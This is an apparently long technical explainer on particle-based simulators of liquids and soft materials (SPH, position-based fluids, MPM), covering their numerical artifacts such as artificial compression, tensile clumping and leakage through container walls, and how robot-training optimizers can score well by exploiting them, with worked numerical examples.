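# How Robot Policies and Optimizers Exploit Errors in Particle-Based Simulations of Liquids and Soft Materials

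## How do particle simulators work, and what does it mean to exploit one?

A particle-based simulator is a computer program that represents a liquid, a heap of sand or a lump of dough as many small moving points and computes, in very short time steps, how those points push and pull on one another. Roboticists use these simulators to teach robots to pour, scoop, cut and shape, since a simulated robot can practise a pour many thousands of times without spilling real liquid. Most of the simulators' errors are well known: liquid shrinks under pressure, particles clump together or slip through the side of a container, dough breaks apart for no physical reason, and sloshing dies out too soon. These errors become a problem when a computer search, rather than a person, chooses the robot's motions. The search keeps whichever motion scores best, and sometimes that motion works only because of one of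 these errors. Engineers then say that the search has exploited the simulator, without implying that the software intended anything.

For a robot arm to rehearse pouring 200 ml of water from a jug into a cup, the simulator has to compute where the water is at each instant, how fast it moves, how the walls of the jug and cup deflect it, and how much ends up in the cup, which determines the score. The water starts as one body, thins into a stream, breaks into drops and becomes one body again. This is awkward for a simulator that divides the material into a mesh of connected cells, because a mesh tangles when the material deforms far from its original shape (Jiang, Schroeder and colleagues, 2016, *The Material Point Method for Simulating Continuum Materials*). Particles have no connections to tangle, and a drop is simply some particles that have moved away from the rest. Schenck and Fox (2018)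 chose particles for another reason in *SPNets*, a study of robots handling liquids: particles give better resolution with less computation when the liquid is sparse. With a grid covering all the space between jug and cup, most of the computation would be for air.

Each particle represents a piece of continuous material, not a molecule or a droplet. If the particles are 5 mm apart, each represents 0.125 ml, so the 200 ml of water takes 1,600 particles.

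### Smoothed-particle hydrodynamics

Astrophysicists developed smoothed-particle hydrodynamics (SPH) in the 1970s, and computer-graphics researchers later used it to simulate water. *Smoothed Particle Hydrodynamics Techniques for the Physics Based Simulation of Fluids* (Koschier, Bender and colleagues, 2020) describes the basic version, which repeats the same few computations at every time step.

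Smoothed particle hydrodynamics starts from a kernel, a weighting function that sets how strongly one particle affects another at a given distance. A usable kernel integrates to one over all space, treats all directions alike and drops to zero beyond a fixed reach, so that each particle interacts only with its neighbours. In the common cubic spline kernel, a neighbour at half the reach has a quarter of the weight it would have at zero distance, and a neighbour at three quarters of the reach has about 3%. Koschier and colleagues recommend a reach of twice the particle size, or 10 mm for 5 mm particles, which gives each particle in the middle of the water some 30 to 40 neighbours.

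Density comes next. The density at particle *i* is the sum of its neighbours' masses (and its own), each multiplied by its kernel weight:

ρᵢ = Σⱼ mⱼ W(xᵢ − xⱼ)

The program assigns a high density to crowded particles and a low density to scattered ones. It then computes pressure from density with a formula such as p = k(ρ/ρ₀ − 1), where ρ₀ is the liquid's density at rest and *k* is a stiffness that the user picks. Pressure therefore appears only once the particles have crowded together a little, so simulated water has to shrink slightly before it can hold anything up.

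Pressure differences push each particle away from the side where pressure is higher, and viscosity and gravity add further forces. The program updates each particle's velocity from the total force, then its position from the new velocity, and starts the next step by computing the density again.

The sum over neighbours is only an approximation, and its accuracy depends on how the particles are arranged. The smooth kernel reproduces constant and linear quantities exactly under the integral, but Koschier and colleagues note that a sum over scattered points may not reproduce even a constant quantity correctly. A particle at the water's surface has no neighbours on the air side, so its computed density is too low. Walls cause a similar problem. The simplest remedy is to line them with immobile fluid particles that push others away, but this doesn't guarantee that particles won't pass through.

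The other is computing time. To remain stable, a simulation must not let any particle travel too far in one step, and the usual rule allows about 0.4 of a particle's width. Water that has fallen 20 cm into a cup moves at about 2 m/s, so with 5 mm particles the step can be no longer than a thousandth of a second, and a ten-second pour takes ten thousand steps. Halving the particle size halves the permitted step and multiplies the number of particles by eight, so the same pour takes sixteen times as much computation. Someone who needs many practice pours therefore has a strong reason to keep the particles coarse. The methods also come out of a graphics tradition, and Koschier and colleagues write that graphics research gives priority to stable and efficient simulation, with numerical accuracy often secondary. That priority is sensible for a film but more worrying when a robot's behaviour depends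 on the result.

Position-based fluids (PBF) take this priority further. The method in Macklin and Müller's *Position Based Fluids* corrects density by moving particles directly, without computing pressure and then force. It first moves each particle under gravity to a predicted position and measures how far the density there differs from the rest density. It then shifts the particles along the direction that changes the density fastest, to reduce the difference, and repeats this a few times. Each particle's velocity is the distance it actually moved divided by the time step. In their test, a rabbit-shaped body of liquid dropped into a pool, the simulation was stable with steps of 0.016 seconds, while a good SPH solver of the day needed steps a tenth as long. The correction stops after a fixed number of rounds, typically two to four, even if the density is still off, so how far the water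 compresses depends partly on how much computation the user allows. Macklin and Müller acknowledge that position-based methods damp motion more than they should, and they add an optional correction that restores some of the lost swirl.

### One step of the material point method

SPH suits water, but dough and wet sand resist changes of shape and keep the dents that a tool leaves, so simulating them requires a record of how each piece has deformed. The material point method (MPM) stores that record on the particles and solves the equations of motion on a grid. Each particle carries its mass, position, velocity and a small matrix called the deformation gradient, which relates the present shape of its piece of material to the original shape. If two nearby points in the dough started 1 mm apart and are now 1.1 mm apart, the matrix records that 10% stretch. Its determinant is the ratio of the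 piece's present volume to its original volume, so a value of 1 means that the volume has not changed.

*On the Numerical Reliability of Differentiable Physics-Based Optimization for Robotic Material Manipulation* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one simulation step as current robotics code runs it. The code first transfers mass and momentum from the particles to the grid. It divides each particle's mass among the nearby grid nodes, using weights that sum to one.

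In a one-dimensional example, grid nodes are 1 cm apart along a line and a 10 mg particle is at 3.3 cm. With the quadratic weights that are standard in this kind of code, the particle gives 6.6 mg of its mass to the node at 3 cm, 3.2 mg to the node at 4 cm and 0.2 mg to the node at 2 cm. (In three dimensions the same rule applies along each axis, and the particle reaches 27 nodes.) A second 10 mg particle at 4.4 cm gives 5.9 mg to the node at 4 cm. If the first particle moves right at 1 m/s while the second stands still, the node at 4 cm has 9.1 mg of mass, but only 3.2 mg of it came from the moving particle, so the node's velocity is about 0.35 m/s.

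MPM particles never interact directly, so the two particles affect each other only through that blended velocity. This causes some of the method's faults. Blending smooths out differences in velocity, which can damp motion. Distance can also break the connection between particles. A particle at 5.6 cm would reach only the nodes at 5, 6 and 7 cm, so it would share no node with the particle at 3.3 cm. Without other particles between them, the two could not pull on each other, however strong the dough.

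Next the program updates the grid. It computes each particle's stress from its deformation gradient, using a formula for the material, and then computes the forces these stresses produce on the nodes. These forces and gravity give each node a new velocity. In this step the program also checks whether any node or particle lies inside a tool or container. If one does, the program removes the part of its velocity that points further in, measured relative to the moving tool or container, and slows the sliding part according to the friction coefficient.

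Each particle then gets its new velocity from the same nodes with the same weights, along with a small matrix *C* that describes how velocity varies around it. The program moves the particle and updates its deformation gradient *F* to (I + Δt·C)F, where I is the identity matrix and Δt the time step. If the stress exceeds the material's yield limit, the program makes part of the deformation permanent. This limit can be a fixed resistance to shear for dough, while for sand it rises with pressure, as it does in a real heap. The program then clears the grid for the next step.

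The basic SPH scheme recomputes density from the particles' current positions at every step, so an error in density does not itself carry over. MPM instead computes each particle's deformation by multiplying thousands of small changes together, so an error made early in a simulated kneading can still be there at the end.

### Simulators in current use

Newton is an open-source physics engine that NVIDIA, Google DeepMind and Disney Research develop together under the Linux Foundation, according to NVIDIA's *Newton Physics*. It reached version 1.0 in 2026. NVIDIA's *Newton Adds Contact-Rich Manipulation and Locomotion Capabilities for Industrial Robotics* describes using its MPM solver to simulate granular ground for walking robots and a different solver for cables, cloth and soft solids. Newton works with Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's framework for training robots, whose version 3.0 appeared at a robotics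 conference in November 2026. PhysX, NVIDIA's older engine, has a position-based particle solver for liquids and grains, and Genesis, another open-source simulator, includes MPM, SPH and position-based solvers. FleX, an earlier NVIDIA simulator, is used in much of the research on liquids and soft materials. It is based on *Unified Particle Physics for Real-Time Applications*, in which Macklin, Müller and colleagues extended position-based dynamics to simulate liquids, cloth and solids together.

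Industry is more interested in other materials for now. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), NVIDIA's account of the November conference, lists aligning gears, connecting cables and assembling small components first among delicate tasks.

### Three ways to search with a simulator

A simulator only predicts the result of a given robot action. Researchers use three main kinds of search to propose those actions.

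Reinforcement learning searches for a policy, a rule (nearly always a neural network) that maps what the robot observes to what it does next. The training program runs the policy, gives it a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts the network to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Zhang, Yu and colleagues used this method to train policies to spread, gather and flip food-like materials in FleX, as described in *Learning to Manipulate Amorphous Materials* (2020). Their policies controlled animated characters, but policies for physical robots are trained the same way. The policy received a coarse 32-by-32 map of the amount of material around the tool and chose the tool's next target position and angle. Forty-nine copies of the scene ran in parallel on one graphics processor, and each round of training used 49,000 simulation steps. They report that much of the effort went into finding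 rewards that worked, because there were no ready-made ones for scattering or gathering rice.

Trajectory optimization searches for one sequence of actions for one situation. It often uses a differentiable simulator, which computes the outcome and its gradient, meaning how the outcome would change if each action changed slightly. Schenck and Fox built position-based fluids out of neural-network layers to get these gradients, and used them to tilt a plate so that a puddle in the middle ran off into a chosen one of eight surrounding bowls. The optimizer re-planned a short stretch of motion at every time step. It dipped the plate towards the bowl, waited until the liquid had gathered speed, and then brought the plate back upright, which carried the liquid further. Only dipping the plate would have dropped the liquid short of the bowl. For seven of the eight bowls, all of the liquid landed in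 the chosen bowl.

Design optimization changes the shape or makeup of an object, such as the curve of a scoop or the distribution of material inside a flexible part, and keeps the actions fixed. *MOTO* (2026) optimizes the distribution of material with an implicit version of MPM, which solves for a balance of forces on the grid and passes the resulting displacements back to the particles.

These searches probably run different risks. Reinforcement learning tries many semi-random actions, so it has more chances to stumble on a rare glitch. A gradient-based optimizer explores less, but it follows any slope in the score, including one created by an error. A design search can change the walls themselves, so it can drift towards shapes that the contact computation handles badly unless someone forbids those shapes.

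### Artifacts, exploitation and the replay test

An artifact is simulation behaviour that comes from the numerical method rather than the physics it is meant to model. A policy, trajectory or design exploits an artifact when it scores well because of that artifact, so its score falls when the artifact is removed. The presence of artifacts during training is not enough to count as exploitation, because every particle simulation has them and most successful policies were trained with them present.

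Three situations look alike. Suppose the pouring robot's cup holds 200 ml to the brim and the score is the amount of water in it at the end. If a fast pour compresses the simulated water so that 210 ml fits, the robot is exploiting an artifact. If particles instead seep through the cup's thin base, so that a typical pour loses 10 ml, an artifact is lowering the score. The search may then settle on an oddly slow pour that leaks less, which can make the real robot worse than it need be, but this isn't exploitation, because fixing the leak would raise the score. Finally, if someone has set the viscosity for water when the robot will be pouring syrup, the simulator may be solving its equations accurately for the wrong liquid. Smaller particles won't fix that, and someone has to measure the syrup's viscosity.

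Numerical errors and wrong material parameters can be hard to tell apart. Researchers often choose parameters by adjusting them until the simulation matches observations, so a simulator that loses motion too quickly could match real water with a viscosity set too low. The two errors would cancel in the scene used for matching but might not cancel elsewhere. There may also be no single correct set of parameters. Yang and colleagues say their earlier fits to a dough-like material produced several different sets, depending on the starting guess and on how they measured the mismatch. Missing physics is another category. In the FleX scenes of Zhang and colleagues, the material had no effect on the tool's motion, so a knife would pass through stiff dough as easily as through honey. A policy that relied on this would fail on a robot, and refining the particles would not help, because the cause would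 be a modelling choice and not a numerical error.

To test for exploitation, researchers can record the actions that scored well, replay them in a simulation where only the artifact has been removed or changed, and see whether they still succeed. In the overfilled cup, a replay with enough correction rounds to hold the water at its proper volume sends the extra 10 ml over the rim, and the score drops. With the leaking cup the score goes up, and with the syrup it hardly changes until someone changes the viscosity. The test replays recorded actions because a policy that observes the water can react to the change and partly make up for it, which hides what the original success depended on. Running the policy again is still useful for finding out whether it can cope with the change.

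Watching a motion is not a reliable way to tell whether it exploits the simulator. The dip, pause and return of Schenck and Fox's plate uses momentum in a way a waiter would recognise, though it looks like a trick. Replaying the motion with less damping would show whether its timing also relies on how quickly that particular solver drains momentum.

A fall in the score is evidence of exploitation only if it is larger than the spread among repeated runs of the same simulation. Identical simulations do not always give identical results on a graphics processor, and Yang and colleagues traced the differences to thousands of threads adding up particle contributions in an order that varies from run to run. The score can also fall because the plan is fragile, for example if it aims the stream at the very edge of the cup, where any disturbance would spoil it. Shifting the jug by a millimetre in the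 original simulator is an easy check for this. If the shift lowers the score as much as removing the artifact does, the evidence for exploitation is weak. It is also not always possible to change one thing at a time. Macklin and Müller add a small repulsion between particles to prevent clumping, which also creates a false surface tension whose strength varies with particle size and time step. Replaying the plan with finer particles therefore also changes the liquid's behaviour slightly.

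A behavior that succeeds when replayed in a second simulation may still exploit an error, because both simulations may share it. For example, if the cup has the same porous wall in both simulations, water will leak through it each time.

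## Why does simulated liquid shrink under load and clump when pulled?

The 200 ml cup held 210 ml of simulated water because the water shrank. Real water shrinks too, but at the bottom of a full cup it is less than a millionth denser than at the top. Simulated water is often half a percent denser there, and sometimes much more, mostly because engineers make it softer on purpose to save computing time. Clumping comes from the same part of the program. The formula that pushes crowded particles apart also pulls sparse ones together, and in SPH that pull can make them clump.

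### Why engineers soften the water

When falling water lands in a cup, the water above it slows down only once a pressure wave has travelled up to it. Pressure waves move at the speed of sound, about 1,480 m/s in water. In one SPH time step, a particle can affect only the particles within its kernel's reach, and if the step is so long that the wave should have gone well past them, the computation becomes unstable. *Weakly compressible SPH for free surface flows* (Becker and Teschner, 2007) therefore limits the step to about 0.4 of the particle size divided by the speed of sound. For 5 mm particles and real water, that is 1.4 millionths of a second, so a ten-second pour takes more than seven million steps, compared with ten thousand if only particle speed limited the step.

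Weakly compressible SPH avoids most of this cost by giving the water a false and much lower sound speed, a device called artificial compressibility. Monaghan extended SPH to liquids with a free surface in *Simulating free surface flows with SPH* (1994), with breaking dams and waves running up a beach as examples, and later work credits him with the approach. Its pressure law is

p = B((ρ/ρ₀)⁷ − 1), with B = ρ₀c²/7

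where ρ₀ is again the density at rest and *c* is the sound speed that the user chooses. The exponent is close to that of real water, which Bilotta, Zarei and colleagues (2026), in *Computational performance versus numerical accuracy in the acoustic terms of weakly-compressible SPH*, put at about 7.5. It makes the water stiffen quickly as it is squeezed. A density 10% too high produces thirteen times the pressure of a density 1% too high, where a linear law would produce ten times.

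Becker and Teschner choose the sound speed *c* based on the relative density error, which grows roughly as v²/c², where *v* is the speed of the flow. If *c* is ten times the top speed, the error is about 1%. For a collapsing column of water 4 m high, which reaches about 8.9 m/s, they use a sound speed of 88.5 m/s and a time step of 0.00045 seconds. Bilotta and colleagues add that the top speed used in this rule has to include √(gH), where *g* is gravity and *H* the depth, even if the water is standing still, because otherwise the column collapses under its own weight. DualSPHysics, a widely used SPH program, follows the same tenfold rule, according to *State-of-the-art SPH solver DualSPHysics* (2021).

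*SPHM* (2022), which describes a teaching-sized SPH package, points out that the user must estimate the top speed before the simulation starts. This is difficult in robotics because the search chooses the motions. If an engineer sets *c* for a gentle pour and the policy learns to pour from higher up at twice the speed, the density error becomes four times as large without any warning. *A variable speed of sound formulation for weakly compressible smoothed particle hydrodynamics* (2023) proposes letting *c* vary during the run. The aim is to save computing time, but a sound speed that rose with the flow would probably also protect against this problem.

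Besides requiring a shorter time step, a stiffer law amplifies errors in the density sum, because the pressure error is the relative density error multiplied by ρ₀c². With a sound speed of 14 m/s, a density error of 0.1% produces a false pressure of about 200 Pa, equal to the weight of 2 cm of water. At the real speed of sound, the same error would produce more than 2 million Pa, the pressure under about 200 m of water. Bilotta and colleagues write that such fluctuations make it extremely difficult to simulate still water in a box, even though this is one of the simplest cases. Some softness is therefore useful when the kernel sum is only roughly right.

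### A cup of water 10 cm deep

The pressure at the bottom of 10 cm of water is 1000 × 9.81 × 0.1 = 981 Pa, because the bottom layer has to hold up everything above it. This is true in the simulator too, once the water has settled. Koschier and colleagues make the point that the stiffness in a pressure law therefore sets the compression and not the pressure. To find the compression, turn the law around:

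ρ = ρ₀(1 + p/B)^(1/7)

Water that falls 10 cm reaches 1.4 m/s, so the tenfold rule gives c = 14 m/s. Then B is 28,000 Pa, p/B is 0.035, and the bottom layer is about 0.5% too dense. A user who wants a faster simulation might choose c = 3 m/s, about twice the top speed. That lowers B to 1,286 Pa and raises p/B to 0.76, which makes the bottom layer about 8% too dense. The table compares these choices with real water, for 5 mm particles and a straight-sided cup that is 10 cm deep and holds 200 ml.

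| Sound speed | Steps in a ten-second pour | Extra density at the bottom | Water the cup holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,480 m/s (real) | 7,400,000 | 0.00005% | 200 ml |
| 14 m/s | 70,000 | 0.5% | 200.5 ml |
| 3 m/s | 15,000 | 8% | 209 ml |

The last column comes from adding up the extra density over the whole depth. The extra density is greatest at the bottom and zero at the surface, so its average is a little over half the bottom value. With a sound speed of 3 m/s, water that should fill a 10 cm column stands only 9.6 cm high, and the cup holds another 9 ml (about 75 particles) before it overflows. At 14 m/s the level drops by a quarter of a millimetre, which hardly matters for a pour.

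That calculation is for water at rest. A stream landing at 2 m/s can add up to 2,000 Pa where it hits the floor of the cup, twice the pressure of the standing water. The water there is briefly almost 19% too dense with c = 3 m/s, and about 1.5% too dense with c = 14 m/s. Under the tenfold rule, c should be 20 m/s for this stream.

Becker and Teschner compared their pressure law with a linear one by simulating a dam break in a corner with 130,000 particles. They made the linear law as stiff as the same time step allowed. The highest density was 1.01 times the starting density with their law and 4.06 times with the linear one. In a smaller scene with 16,000 particles, the figures were 1.01 and 1.2. They also found that the linear law's error grows with the amount of fluid, so a linear stiffness tuned on a shallow puddle could give large density errors in a full jug.

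### Shrinking in position-based fluids and MPM

In position-based fluids, compression depends on the number of correction rounds rather than on a sound speed set by the user. Macklin and Müller explain that each round passes corrections only between immediate neighbours, so convergence slows as the number of particles grows. In a deep cup, the floor stops the bottom layer, the next round pushes the layers just above it, and the rounds may end before the top has moved. The same number of rounds therefore leaves liquid more compressed in a jug than in a saucer.

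Diaz, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Position-Based Fluids*, compared five particle solvers on two colliding columns of liquid, with four rounds per step and 240 steps per second. Position-based fluids had the largest density error and the largest swings in density, even as the liquid was coming to rest. Their proposed solver had a smaller error, but it too compressed noticeably when they cut it to two rounds and 30 steps per second. It remained stable throughout, which is useful but makes the error harder for a roboticist to notice than an explosion would be, so a training run can continue and produce scores despite the compression.

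More rounds or shorter time steps reduce the error but take proportionally more computation. *Adaptive Position-Based Fluids* (2016) saves some of that computation by setting each particle's number of rounds according to a level of detail. For a robot, the liquid in the receiving cup and under the tool would need the high level of detail, since the score depends on those places.

MPM liquids usually have an equation of state, so everything above about soft water applies to them. Errors also build up over time, because MPM updates each particle's recorded volume step by step instead of measuring how crowded the particle is. Koschier and colleagues explain in general terms that this approach treats the current density as correct, so it reduces new changes in volume but never detects existing errors. The liquid's volume therefore drifts, typically downward.

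The drift can start with a common shortcut in MPM codes for liquids, which store only the volume ratio *J* and multiply it by 1 + Δt·tr(C) at each step, where tr(C) is the rate at which the flow around the particle spreads apart. The exact factor is det(I + Δt·C), and the shortcut drops the terms in Δt² and higher. In water that swirls at ω radians per second, the dropped term is (ωΔt)². At about three turns a second (ω = 20) and a step of 0.0001 seconds, this is four parts in a million per step, which adds up to 4% after one second, or ten thousand steps. The stored volume would still be correct for water, but the particles would take up 4% more volume. In a flow that stretches one way and narrows another, the dropped term has the opposite sign and the liquid shrinks. Updating the whole deformation matrix instead of only *J* removes this error, but the program still never compares the stored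 volume with the particles' positions.

Other particle methods also have trouble conserving volume. *Point Cloud Movement For Fully Lagrangian Meshfree Methods* (2017) notes that this is an issue even in methods where each particle carries a fixed mass, which makes mass conservation trivial. In its test of liquid sloshing in a tank, the simplest way of moving the points, which has a first-order error in the time step, conserved volume least accurately.

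The particles in an MPM liquid can also bunch up. Baumgarten and Kamrin's *A general fluid-sediment mixture model and constitutive theory* (2018) attributes this to stagnation points, where a flow meets an obstacle and divides, as when a stream of water hits the floor of a cup. MPM uses its particles as sample points for the sums on the grid, so bunching makes those sums wrong, and Baumgarten and Kamrin saw "extremely spurious flows" in some simulations.

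There are several standard corrections:

- Compute the density afresh from the particles' positions. This removes the drift, but Koschier and colleagues warn that the volume then oscillates, because the pressure overcorrects.
- Measure the gap between the density that the points represent and the physical density, and close it a little at each step. *Volume and Mass Conservation in Lagrangian Meshfree Methods* (2023) does this with an artificial expansion or compression, up to a limit that the user sets, and can do so by moving the points without changing their velocities.
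- Nudge bunched particles apart. In the method that Baumgarten and Kamrin introduced, known as δ-correction, the program adds up the particle volume that has gathered at each grid node and checks how far it exceeds the node's own volume. It then moves the particles in the direction that reduces the excess fastest. *A semi-implicit double-point Material Point Method for both free-surface flow and seepage* (2026) uses it where water enters soil and its particles suddenly swell and overlap. *Mixed material point method formulation, stabilization, and validation for a unified analysis* (2024) prefers it to methods that compare particles pair by pair, because searching for each particle's neighbours is expensive in MPM.

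Liquid also goes missing through the walls of containers, which is a separate fault with its own causes.

### Why pulling makes SPH particles clump

In SPH, two particles under equal tension pull on each other with a force proportional to the steepness of the kernel at the distance between them. For a cubic spline kernel with a reach of 10 mm, the steepness is greatest at 3.3 mm. The pull is 75% of its maximum at the normal particle spacing of 5 mm, 96% at 4 mm, and 48% at 6 mm.

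If particles in a row under tension are 5 mm apart and one moves 1 mm to the left, its left neighbour is 4 mm away and its right neighbour 6 mm away. The pull to the left is then twice as strong as the pull to the right, so the particle moves further left. A rubber band does the opposite, because the side that stretches more pulls harder. The computed stress could in principle counteract this movement, but it doesn't when every second particle shifts the same way. In one dimension, a particle's density depends on the distance between its left and right neighbours. That distance stays the same, so the simulation applies no restoring force, and the particles gather into pairs or clumps with gaps between them.

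Swegle, Hicks and Attaway (1995), in *Smoothed particle hydrodynamics stability analysis*, turned this into an exact condition. With tension counted as positive, SPH is unstable when

W″ × stress > 0

where W″ is the second derivative of the kernel at the neighbour's distance, or how its slope changes. For the cubic spline W″ is negative up to a third of the reach and positive beyond it, so it changes sign at 3.3 mm in this example. A neighbour at 5 mm is on the positive side, so tension is unstable and compression is stable. The longer account that the group wrote at Sandia National Laboratories, Swegle, Attaway and colleagues (1994), in *An Analysis of Smoothed Particle Hydrodynamics*, adds that there is no threshold: any tension will do, however slight. More artificial viscosity only slows the growth of the clumps. They also warn that the clumping resembles fracture but is a numerical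 artifact.

*A stable SPH with adaptive B-spline kernel* (2020) shows that a tiny disturbance can disorder a block of particles under uniform stress. Giving the central particle a velocity of one ten-millionth of a metre per second visibly disordered the block within 5 millionths of a second.

Compression can cause a similar instability. When neighbours are closer than 3.3 mm, W″ is negative and the pushing between them becomes unstable. Price's *Smoothed Particle Hydrodynamics* (2011) reports that with the cubic spline in three dimensions, particles start to pair up once each has more than about 65 neighbours. Widening the kernel to make the density sum more accurate can therefore produce pairs of particles that behave as one.

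The program computes tension even in kitchen water, which is rarely under real tension. With a regular cubic arrangement and the kernel above, a particle in the top layer has a computed density of 85% of the rest density because it has no neighbours on the air side. The pressure law with c = 14 m/s converts that into a suction of 19,000 Pa, nineteen times the real pressure at the bottom of the cup. The same happens in thin streams and around drops, where most particles are near a surface. *Meshfree simulation of multiphase flows with SPH family methods* (2020), a review, also lists false voids that open in the liquid where the pressure is negative.

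### Remedies for clumping, and their side effects

The easiest remedy is to set negative pressure to zero. Diaz and colleagues do this in all their tests, as does the simulator that Schenck and Fox built for their tilting plate. Macklin and Müller point out that particles then lose cohesion. Streams probably fray too early, and suction disappears, so if the simulation also has no air pressure, water does not rise when a robot draws up a pipette's plunger.

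Monaghan published a different remedy in 2000, an artificial stress that pushes particles apart when they get too close. Macklin and Müller adapted it to position-based fluids as a correction term

−k (W(r)/W(Δq))⁴

where *r* is the distance between two particles, Δq is a fixed short distance, and *k* is about 0.1. With a reach of 10 mm and Δq at 2 mm, the repulsion at 5 mm is about a twentieth of its strength at 2 mm, so it acts mainly on particles that are about to clump.

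The anti-clumping term creates false cohesion as a side effect. Because it only pushes particles apart, it holds the density slightly below the rest density. The solver responds by drawing neighbours inward, and the liquid contracts as if it had surface tension. Macklin and Müller call this a non-physical artifact and say that the user has to balance clumping against the strength of the false surface tension. One way to limit the damage is to apply the artificial stress only along the direction in which the material is under tension, an approach that *An adaptive approach to remove tensile instability in SPH* (2023) attributes to earlier work.

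That paper changes the kernel's shape so that W″ is negative at the neighbours in the direction of tension, and reports that this prevented the instability in its simulations. Swegle and colleagues showed that a kernel that is stable in tension is unstable in compression, so a single fixed kernel can't solve the problem. The program has to keep adjusting the shape as the stress changes, which adds computation at every step.

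Particle shifting moves particles a short distance towards emptier places after each step, to keep them evenly spread. The 2020 review describes δ⁺-SPH, a version of SPH that combines shifting with a separate control on tensile instability. Shifting moves material without applying a force, so a particle lifted by a tenth of a millimetre gains energy that nothing supplied. Careless shifting near the surface can also push particles out of the liquid. The δ-correction in MPM shares at least the first of these problems. Each step's shift is tiny, but the shifts add up over a long pour.

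### What an optimizer could gain

The solver studies above document the errors in simulation, but none of them used an optimizer to choose the motions. They therefore don't show an optimizer exploiting these errors, though it is possible.

With c = 3 m/s, a search can pour 209 ml into a 200 ml cup without a penalty if the score rewards each particle in the cup and penalizes each one on the table. A robot that repeats the pour with real water spills about 9 ml. A score based on reaching a fill line has the same fault because too much water fits below the line. The search could gain more by pouring hard at the very end, because the landing stream briefly compresses the water. If the episode stops before the water springs back, the score includes liquid that was about to spill. Both exploits gain very little at c = 20 m/s, and neither works if the task only fills the cup halfway.

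**Pressing material into too small a space.** A flat tool 5 cm on a side needs about 66 N to make water 10% too dense if c = 14 m/s, which is well within the strength of many robot arms. At c = 3 m/s it needs 3 N. Real water would require some 740,000 N, the weight of about 75 tonnes. A search that packs liquid or a soft filling into a mould, and scores each attempt by how much is inside, could exploit this softness and rate an overfull mould as a good result. In simulators where the tool follows its path regardless of resistance, as in the FleX scenes of Zhang and colleagues, the force required does not limit how far the tool can compress the material.

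*Cell-Constrained Particles for Incompressible Fluids* (2024) reports a related loss of volume in a solver without collision detection. When a large obstacle fell into a tank, particles at the bottom ended up inside it, and the liquid lost a significant part of its volume. A tool that pins liquid against the floor of a tray could cause the same loss. Whether the liquid recovers depends on the solver. Diaz and colleagues started a ball of fluid at seven times its rest density, and one of the five solvers stayed stable but never returned the fluid to its proper volume. In a solver like that, one hard squeeze early in an episode could improve the score for the rest of it.

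Real water can bulge only a few millimetres above the rim of a spoon before it runs over. In simulation, false cohesion could hold up a heap of 5 mm particles three layers high. A policy could learn to scoop such heaps and move them quickly, or to throw a stream that stays in one piece until it reaches a narrow cup. Macklin and Müller document the cohesion, but not a robot that used it.

Some simulators model cohesion deliberately. Schenck and Fox's solver has a separate cohesion term with a user-set constant, so a wrong value there is a wrong material parameter. In nine simulated sequences of a ladle scooping and pouring, their optimizer recovered the cohesion and viscosity that had generated the motion, even from a two-dimensional silhouette of the liquid. In a solver with an anti-clumping term, the same procedure would mix this cohesion with the artificial cohesion that the term produces.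 The fitted constant would probably be too low, because the repulsion already supplies part of the pull, and it would be wrong again if the particle size changed.

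## Why do particles pass through cups, spoons and blades?

Most robotics codes that use MPM represent a cup as a signed distance field, a function that gives the distance from any point to the cup's surface, with a minus sign for points inside the solid wall. At every step the program evaluates the function at a set of points and corrects the motion wherever a point lies inside the wall. Water leaks if the wall falls between those points, the correction is too weak, or a particle jumps across the wall between two checks.

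### Checking the wall at grid nodes

The points are usually the grid nodes, because MPM already computes velocities there. *PlasticineLab* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2021), a set of ten tasks in which a tool shapes plasticine, handles contact this way.

Suppose the nodes are 5 mm apart and the cup has a 2 mm floor, lying between heights of 1.5 mm and 3.5 mm. The nodes at 0 and 5 mm are both outside the floor, so the program corrects nothing and the water falls through. If the cup rises by 2 mm, the floor covers the nodes at 5 mm and starts to block the water. A level floor at a random height covers a layer of nodes two times out of five. A tilted wall covers nodes in some strips and misses them in others, so it has holes that move as the robot moves the cup.

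Even a floor that covers a layer of nodes leaks. For a particle level with that layer, the standard quadratic weights average the vertical velocities of three layers, with a weight of three quarters on the floor's layer and an eighth on each of the layers above and below. If the floor stops its own layer but the water at the other two is still falling at full speed, the particle sinks through the floor at a quarter of that speed.

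Smaller cells help, but reducing them from 5 mm to 2 mm takes about 39 times as much computation if the number of particles per cell stays the same and the time step shrinks in proportion to the cell size. *ManiSkill2* (Gu, Xiang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of robot tasks that includes pouring, filling and digging, uses cells of 5 to 15 mm, which are wider than the walls of most kitchenware are thick.

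The grid also causes the opposite fault, in which a tool moves material that it hasn't reached. A node inside a rolling pin influences every particle within one and a half cells, or 7.5 mm here, so the pin can start to flatten dough across a visible gap. Ménager and Carpentier (2026), in *Frictional Contact Solving for Material Point Method*, describe contact detection at nodes as robust but "intrinsically diffuse at the cell scale". Huang and colleagues widen the zone deliberately when they compute gradients, because abrupt contact gives poor ones. They multiply the contact correction at each node by

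s = min(exp(−αd), 1)

where *d* is the node's distance from the tool and α sets how sharply the effect fades. If α were 200 per metre, a node 3.5 mm from the tool would get half of the full correction.

Material can also stick to a tool. *FluidLab* (Xian, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a set of tasks with liquids such as coffee, milk and ice cream, builds some rigid objects out of MPM particles. The object and the liquid then add their momentum to the same grid nodes and get one blended velocity back. They can't slide freely past each other or separate cleanly while they share a node.

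### Springs on the particles

A program can evaluate the distance field at the particles instead. If a particle is a distance *d* inside the wall, the program pushes it back out with a force

F = −kd

as if the wall were a spring of stiffness *k*. ManiSkill2 uses this model, and Gu and colleagues report that it produces fewer artifacts such as penetration than applying contact at the nodes.

Choosing *k* is difficult. Take a cup with a 2 mm floor, 10 cm of water and particles 2 mm apart. The pressure at the bottom is again 981 Pa and each particle covers 4 mm² of floor, so the floor has to push each one up with about 0.0039 N. At k = 1 N/m, a particle has to sink 3.9 mm to get that much force, so it passes through the floor. At k = 10 N/m, the water rests 0.39 mm deep in the floor, which is acceptable.

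A thin wall is weaker than this calculation suggests, because the distance field gives the distance to the nearest surface. Once a particle is past the middle of the floor, the nearest surface is the underside, and the spring pushes it out of the cup. The largest force that can hold a particle in is therefore *k* times half the wall's thickness. For this floor, *k* must be at least 3.9 N/m.

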